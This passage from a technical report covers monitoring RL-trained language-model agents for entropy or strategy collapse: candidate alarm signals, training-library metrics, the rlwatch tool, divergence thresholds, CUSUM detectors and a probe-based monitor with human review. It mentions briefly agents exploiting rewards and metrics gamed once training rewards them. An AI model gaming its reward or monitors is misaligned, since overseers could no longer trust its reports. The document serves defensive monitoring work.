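The rollback rule of Tai and colleagues triggers only after the agent's score has stalled, so it is not strictly an early warning. In *RAGEN-2*, the mutual information between prompts and reasoning fell early, before success declined, but the paper gives evidence of a trend, not of an alarm with a fixed threshold.

| Signal | What it detects | Lead time | Evidence | Known failures |
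|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falling token entropy | Narrower choice of the next token | Varies too much to give a figure | Accompanies many collapses | Falls in successful runs, rose in the collapsed coding run, and rebounds after collapse |
| Falling entropy with a flat score | A run that has stopped improving | None before the stall | One run resumed from an earlier checkpoint | Cannot distinguish a stalled agent from one that has mastered its task |
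| Falling mutual information | Reasoning that depends less on the task | Falls before success does, by no fixed amount | Modest correlation with success across runs | Was lowest in the most successful of 12 Sokoban configurations |
| Mirrored Entanglement Index above 1.013 | Attempts that respond alike to updates | Long, but a poor guide to the date of failure | Threshold set before training, no false-alarm rate | Concentration without collapse on GPQA, and possibly varied wording |
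| Turn count above 1.5 times baseline | Erratic behaviour | About 15 steps | Four failed runs, which also supplied the threshold | Turns fell in the collapsed coding run |
| Three-part rule | An agent that has made itself predictable | 73, 53 and 13 steps | Three of three collapses and one false alarm in 11 healthy runs | Needs an agent that makes predictions, and does not cover collapses with short attempts |

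The three-part rule has the best evidence behind it but applies to the fewest agents, since few have to predict their next observation. Its design is easier to transfer to other agents than its thresholds are. The rule combines a general sign of narrowing with two measures chosen for a particular way of failing. A developer could do the same for another agent, for example by pairing entropy with the share of attempts that contain no tool call.

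To show with 95 per cent confidence that any such rule has a hit rate above 80 per cent, a researcher would need 14 failing runs without a miss. To show with the same confidence that its false-alarm rate is below 10 per cent would take 29 healthy runs without an alarm. At 18 to 24 hours per run, those 43 runs would take about five to six weeks on one of the eight-GPU machines that Wang used.

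## Monitoring tools in training and in use

Few developers can spare 43 runs to test an alarm. Most start with the metrics their training software already records, and these vary with the library and its default settings.

### What training libraries log

TRL and verl, two common libraries for training language models, record different information. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* documents GRPO training in the company's TRL library. verl's *训练配置参数与指标说明*, updated in July 2026, explains verl's settings and metrics.

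| Quantity | TRL | verl |
|---|---|---|
| Average token entropy | Yes | Only if the developer switches it on or uses an entropy bonus |
| Divergence from the starting model | Only with a drift penalty | Only with a drift penalty |
| Spread of rewards | Standard deviation, and the share of attempts in groups with equal rewards | Highest and lowest reward |
| Response length | Yes | Yes |
| Tool calls | Not on the list of metrics | Number per attempt, not divided by tool |
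| Tool shares, strategy labels, mutual information | Developer must add them | Developer must add them |

The drift penalty is off by default in both libraries, and so are verl's entropy calculation and entropy bonus. A developer who accepts verl's defaults therefore gets no entropy chart. The number of tool calls is a poor replacement, because it could stay at ten per task throughout training while search rises from 40 to 91 per cent of the research agent's calls.

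Metrics with the same name can also measure different things. TRL computes its reward standard deviation over the whole batch, while swift, another training library, computes it within each group of attempts and then averages. If every attempt at half the tasks succeeds and every attempt at the other half fails, the batch figure is 0.5, which looks healthy, but the group figure is zero and the rewards give GRPO no learning signal. TRL also reports the share of attempts in groups with equal rewards, which would reveal the problem by showing 100 per cent.

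Some of verl's other defaults make convergence harder to detect or reverse. Its validation runs draw one answer per task at a temperature of zero, so they can't show whether the agent still varies its approach to a task. The software saves neither the agent's attempts nor any checkpoints unless the developer changes the settings. Without checkpoints, a developer who gets an alarm can't roll the agent back to an earlier version.

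Recording tool shares in TRL takes little code. The library gives each reward function the finished attempts and a way to plot extra metrics next to entropy. A function that returns zero for every attempt can therefore record tool shares without affecting the rewards. When training runs on several processes, each has to record the same set of metrics, so the function should record a zero for any unused tool. The developer can save a strategy label with each attempt in the same way.

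For agents in simulated environments, RLinf's *Training Metrics* recommends the share of episodes that succeed as the truest measure of performance. RLinf also logs episode length, which could be used for one of the three conditions in Wang's alarm rule.

### rlwatch

rlwatch is a small open-source Python library that reads a run's metrics and sends alerts by Slack, Discord, email or webhook, so nobody has to keep checking the charts. It takes up about 20 MB when installed, and attaching it to a TRL run takes two lines of code. Closer integration with verl was planned but not yet available in the first public release.

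The entropy detector, which rlwatch's *Entropy collapse* describes, works as follows:

1. It ignores the first 20 steps as a warm-up.
2. It then counts consecutive steps with entropy below 1.0. A step above that level resets the count.
3. At 25 steps, half the set number, it sends a warning.
4. At 50 steps it sends a critical alert.
5. If entropy recovers, both alerts re-arm, so a second collapse can trigger them again.

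If entropy drops below the threshold at step 101 and stays there, the warning comes at step 125 and the critical alert at step 150. A noisy run whose entropy rises above the threshold once every 25 steps never triggers either.

The default threshold is far too high for many language models. Token entropy started at about 0.25 nats in Xu and colleagues' GRPO run and at 0.188 in Verma's search agent. In either run, rlwatch would send its warning at about step 45 and its critical alert at about step 70, whether or not anything was wrong. Entropy would never rise above 1.0 to re-arm the alerts, so rlwatch would send no alert if a real collapse followed. The documentation suggests lowering the threshold to 0.5 for models that normally run at low entropy, but that is still too high for these two runs.

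According to rlwatch's *Detectors*, a separate limit prevents the same detector from sending two alerts of the same severity within 100 steps. If entropy in the example above recovers at step 160 and immediately collapses again, the second critical alert would be due at step 210. The limit would hold it back because it comes only 60 steps after the first.

The reward-hacking detector flags reward variance above three times its baseline, or rewards that form two clusters. Neither check suits rewards that can only be 0 or 1. Their variance is at most 0.25, so it can't triple if the baseline success rate is between about 10 and 90 per cent. An exploit that earns a reward of 1 on every attempt would reduce the variance to zero. Rewards of 0 and 1 also form two clusters in an ordinary run, so the second check could raise a false alarm.

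rlwatch's *TRL + GRPO end-to-end (CPU, ~5 minutes)* demonstrates the entropy alert on GPT-2, a model with 124 million parameters, which learns to answer "YES" to 20 prompts. With a learning rate of 0.01, entropy collapses and the critical alert comes at about step 150. The tutorial then suggests a learning rate of 0.000005, at which no alert should appear, and calls this a guarantee against false positives. But that rate is 2,000 times lower, so the model may hardly change in the 200 steps of the demonstration. The comparison shows that the software works, but it says little about false alarms in runs that are learning well.

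The recommended response to an entropy alert is to cut the learning rate to a fifth of its current value or strengthen the drift penalty. rlwatch's documentation says the cut "almost always rescues the run" but gives no data. Wang, however, found no way to recover a collapsed agent.

### Verma's dashboard

Verma recommends five charts and advises developers to set a level for each before a run begins. The book's suggested levels come from Verma's own runs on one or a few GPUs, and Verma calls them "starting points, not universals".

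| Chart | Level or sign of trouble | Possible weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | Below 0.10 for about 10 steps | Wang's healthy or partly healthy runs fell to between 0.04 and 0.095 |
| Reward and its standard deviation | Standard deviation approaching zero | A whole-batch figure can hide groups with equal rewards |
| Divergence from the reference model | Above about 0.5 | Missing by default in TRL and verl |
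| Gradient norm (the size of an update before the learning rate scales it) | Sudden spikes, with clipping at 1.0 | Clipping can hide the spikes |
| Format errors | A rising share | Misses harmful strategies that follow the format |

The gradient chart depends on whether the software measures the norm before or after clipping. verl's guide describes the logged norm as the value after clipping, and the default limit is 1.0. If that description is accurate, even a very large spike would appear as 1.0 with the default limit.

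The charts are more useful together than separately. In the *LEGO-RL* collapse, entropy rose, so an alert for low entropy would not have triggered, but a count of format errors could have caught the commands that the agent wrote as text. Verma also uses the charts to choose a remedy. If the standard deviation of rewards falls to zero because all attempts in each group score the same, the developer should change the tasks or the sampling. If entropy is collapsing, the remedies include a higher upper clipping limit and a lower learning rate.

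Verma claims that most failing runs show warning signs 30 to 100 steps in advance. This is hard to reconcile with the book's catalogue, where the signs of entropy collapse appear at steps 20 to 50. If reward broke down at step 50, no chart could have shown a sign 100 steps earlier, and waiting for ten low readings would use up some of the time available to respond.

A developer can also check entropy before reinforcement learning begins. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* studies models first trained to imitate example answers, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. More of this fine-tuning lowered the best share of problems a Qwen model solved within ten attempts during reinforcement learning with GRPO, from 80.6 to 48.1 per cent. Entropy before GRPO had a correlation of 0.69 with the eventual result.

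The paper proposes rejecting checkpoints with low entropy before training, then checking the remaining ones at step 150 of 400. Rejecting a checkpoint before training saves all of that run's computation, and rejecting it at step 150 saves 62.5 per cent. If the rejection is mistaken, the developer loses a good model. A DeepSeek model did not show the same reversal, so a developer would need to check the relationship for each model family.

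### From tool calls to action distributions

Once an agent is in use, the operator can build action distributions from traces. A trace is a record of one run, made up of spans that each cover one operation, such as a call to a model or a tool. In OpenTelemetry, an open standard for such records, *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* sets naming rules for model calls, and *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* extends them to agents. In April 2026 the rules for model calls still had "Development" status, so an operator should record which version a log follows.

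Honeycomb, a company that sells monitoring software, expects the span that records each tool call to be named `execute_tool` followed by the tool's name. An operator whose spans have other names can rename them with OpenTelemetry's `transform` processor before they reach Honeycomb. Honeycomb's example is Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, whose records include the tool name and a conversation identifier. The operator can therefore count calls by tool and group them by conversation without access to token probabilities.

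These standards specify what to record, but the operator still has to compute the distributions and test them. Arigbabu's package does part of this work by computing entropies from LangChain and Google ADK traces or from exported logs, and the operator chooses the alarm levels. Arigbabu suggests flagging a sudden rise in tool entropy on tasks that normally need one search tool, whereas an operator trying to detect convergence would flag a fall.

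Before counting an agent's tool calls, the operator has to put them into a standard form. Otherwise, two identical searches with their fields in a different order could count as different actions. *DriftGuard* (2026), a method for detecting the effects of changes in an agent's memory, converts each call into a structured record and compares the tool, its arguments and the structure of the calls, ignoring formatting and the order of fields. It scores changes in outcomes separately, because a different action doesn't necessarily affect security or the result of the task.

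The operator then divides the log into windows, such as the latest 50 calls, and compares each with a baseline. A chi-squared test does this by adding up (observed − expected)² ÷ expected over the tools. Based on the research agent's earlier shares, 50 calls should include 20 searches, 15 reads, 10 uses of code and 5 requests to the user. If the window contains 30, 10, 6 and 4, the total is 8.5, of which search contributes 5.0. This exceeds 7.8, the 5 per cent limit for four tools, so the test detects a change.

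*Agent Drift* (2026) uses the same test on tool calls but combines it with 11 other measures in a single stability index. Three tool measures together make up a quarter of the index's weight. If they are weighted equally, a complete change in tool choice affects only about 8 per cent of the index. An operator who wants to detect convergence should therefore chart tool shares separately.

### How large a divergence should trigger an alarm

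The alarm level has to depend on the sample size, because small samples differ from the baseline by chance. *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems* (2026) derives the size of these differences for a broad class of divergences and breaks each divergence down by category, so the operator can see which tool is responsible. For KL divergence with K tools, a baseline of m independent calls and a window of n, the level is approximately

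alarm level = ½ × c × (1/n + 1/m)

where c is the chi-squared limit for K − 1 degrees of freedom.

An operator who tests weekly for a year has 52 chances of a false alarm. *Deciding When to Decide* (2026) handles repeated tests by dividing the acceptable false-alarm rate by the number of tests. For four tools and a baseline of 300 calls, this gives the following levels in nats.

| Calls in the window | One test, 5% false alarms | 52 tests, 5% in total |
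|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.21 | 0.44 |
| 50 | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| 300 | 0.03 | 0.05 |

The research agent's divergence of 0.59 exceeds all of these levels. The approximation is rough for 20 calls because the baseline predicts that only two of them will be requests to the user. It also assumes that the calls are independent, so an operator who counts several calls per task needs higher levels.

Setting alarm levels by simulation avoids both assumptions. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026), a system for monitoring a language model's decisions, sets each alarm level so that at most 5 per cent of simulated streams without a change trigger a false alarm. An operator could do the same with simulated streams made of whole tasks drawn at random from the baseline period.

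The baseline should usually stay fixed. *Deciding When to Decide* sets the baseline from an initial period that the operator knows to contain no change, then freezes it. By default, rlwatch measures divergence against a rolling baseline, which, according to its documentation, "silently follows slow drift". *Control Charts for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) proves that after a sudden change, alarms become no more frequent than before it once the rolling window contains only data from after the change. With a 30-day window, an operator who misses such a change for 30 days will probably never detect it.

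A frozen baseline needs enough data to include rare but legitimate actions. *From Admission to Invariants* (2026) simulates an agent whose tool use drifts over 300 steps without any single action breaking a rule, so a permission check would not detect the drift. The baseline has 50 steps, of which about 5 per cent use either of two risky tools. If the two are equally common, there is a 28 per cent chance that a given one never appears in the baseline, and its first legitimate use would then look new.

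### Detecting slow changes with CUSUM

A gradual shift may never make any one window look unusual. A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) detector adds up small deviations until they become convincing:

S = max(0, previous S + z − k)

Here z is the latest deviation from the baseline, measured in standard deviations, and k is an allowance for ordinary variation. The alarm goes off when S exceeds a limit h. Common choices are k = 0.5 and h = 5.

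Suppose the share of tasks on which the research agent only searches rises from 40 to 50 per cent, and each window covers 50 tasks. The average z is then about 1.4, so S grows by about 0.9 per window and triggers the alarm after about six windows. A rule that triggers the alarm when a single window is more than three standard deviations above the baseline takes about 17 windows on average. Each rule gives a false alarm only once in several hundred windows.

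Alarm levels set for one model may not work for another. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) developed detectors for drifting conversations on GPT-4o-mini, then applied them unchanged to two other models. The CUSUM rule caught 6 of 18 drifting conversations with Llama-3 70B and 1 of 18 with Gemma 3 12B. A simpler threshold rule caught 11 and 16 respectively, but it also went off in 6 of 12 stable conversations with Llama and 3 of 12 with Gemma. Operators who switch models should therefore set the alarm levels again.

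### A complete monitor for the research agent

The following design combines these parts for the research agent with four tools. Its numbers are reasonable starting points, but nobody has tested the design as a whole.

The developer writes 60 probe tasks and keeps them out of training. There are 15 of each type: look-up questions, questions about long documents, data analysis, and requests too vague to answer without asking the user. The agent attempts each task four times at its normal operating temperature, which gives 240 attempts per check. The search tool fails on 12 of the tasks, to test whether the agent can switch to another method. The other tools return saved results, so changes on the web don't affect the comparison. *10 RL Stability Tests That Detect Collapse Before Rewards Drop*, a practitioner's list, recommends a test similar to the search-tool failures, which starts the agent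 in a slightly bad situation and checks whether it recovers.

A fixed rule then gives each attempt one of six strategy labels: search only, search and read, run code, ask first, no tools, or other. The rule merges repeated calls, and if an attempt fits several labels, it gets whichever of them comes first on a fixed list. If more than about 10 per cent of attempts are labelled "other", a person revises the rule and relabels the baseline as well. With 60 attempts per task type, a strategy's share of 30 per cent has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points, or more if attempts at the same task tend to be alike.

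The developer runs the starting model on the probe set five times and keeps the results as a fixed baseline. The software repeats the probes every 25 steps during training. Once the agent is in use, the operator runs them weekly and also tracks the latest 200 real tasks of each type.

The alarm has two stages. The monitor compares the strategy shares within each task type with the baseline, and gives a warning if the divergence is larger than in 99 per cent of simulated checks in which nothing changed. It also reports the effective number of strategies, because the shares can diverge without narrowing. After a warning, the software saves a checkpoint and immediately repeats the probes with new random seeds. If the second result also exceeds the limit, training pauses and a person takes over.

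A run of 400 steps has 16 checks, so the chance of at least one false warning is about 15 per cent. If the repeated probes were independent, the chance of a false second-stage alarm would be about 0.2 per cent. The real figure is higher because both results use the same baseline, so any error in it affects both.

The person reads 15 attempts that use the dominant strategy and five from the baseline for comparison. If a tenth of the dominant strategy's attempts contain a fault, a sample of 15 has a 79 per cent chance of including at least one of them. The person also checks whether success on the probes has changed, using reference answers instead of the training reward.

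| Finding | In training | In use |
|---|---|---|
| Success is steady or higher, and the agent switches when search fails | Continue | Continue |
| Success has fallen, or the agent no longer switches | Roll back to a checkpoint from before the narrowing began, and change the settings | Restore the earlier prompt, memory, tool description or model |
| The strategy exploits the reward or causes harm | Stop, and repair the reward | Suspend the agent |

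One option for a rollback is Tai and colleagues' combination of a larger entropy bonus and a lower learning rate. In use, a person should approve any new baseline. If the monitor replaced the baseline automatically, several small changes could add up to a large one without triggering an alarm.

Probes use most of the compute needed for monitoring. Wong and colleagues' training runs used 256 attempts per step, so 240 extra attempts every 25 steps would add about 4 per cent to the total in a similar run. The baseline would take about as many attempts as five training steps. The labelling rule needs almost no compute. One person would take about 100 minutes to read 20 attempts at five minutes each, though long trajectories could take much longer.

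Some extra measures need much more computation than others. *SHIFT-JEV* gets most of its signals without running the model again, but testing whether reordering the options changes a decision doubles the computation needed for scoring. The paper therefore used that test only with its smallest model, which has 0.6 billion parameters. To measure mutual information by matching reasoning to its prompt, the developer would have to score each of the 240 attempts under all 60 prompts, or 14,400 combinations. Using a sample of the prompts would be more practical.

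### What fails in practice

In real use, changes in the task mix often cause false alarms. If the overall distribution shifts but the distributions within task types and on the probes don't, users are probably asking for different things. If behaviour shifts within task types on real tasks but not on the probes, the cause may be something the probes leave out, such as the agent's stored memory. The operator should then replay some real tasks with the memory removed.

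Many providers of closed models hide some or all of the token probabilities, so the operator can't compute full token entropy or match reasoning to prompts. The operator can still track tool shares and strategy labels, which require only the agent's actions. To estimate how much behaviour varies within a task, the operator has to pay for repeated attempts, which is another reason to keep the probe set small.

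Renaming a tool can look like a complete change of strategy. If "search" becomes "web_search", the old category falls to zero and the new one has no baseline. A table that maps every version of a name to one category prevents this, as long as someone keeps it up to date.

The opposite problem is harder to notice, because a tool can change while its name stays the same. *ProbeID* (2026) replayed calls to a set of tools over 77 days and compared the results with earlier ones. The difference for an AWS recommendation tool rose from 0.10 after one day to 1.00, the maximum, by day 55. An agent might reasonably stop using such a tool, and the agent's log would then look like convergence. At the end of the study, 10 tools appeared to have changed, but *ProbeID* attributed three cases to its own test set-up, so replays need some checking too.

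The monitored number is also no longer a reliable measure if training rewards it. An entropy bonus raises token entropy directly, so if entropy recovers after the developer increases the bonus, that is weak evidence that the agent has regained its range of strategies. Similarly, Kim and colleagues' bonus for using a tool raised tool use far more than accuracy. The same problem can arise without changing the reward if a developer tries many settings and keeps the run with the best monitor readings. The developer should therefore keep some probe tasks out of tuning and use them only to confirm the final choice.
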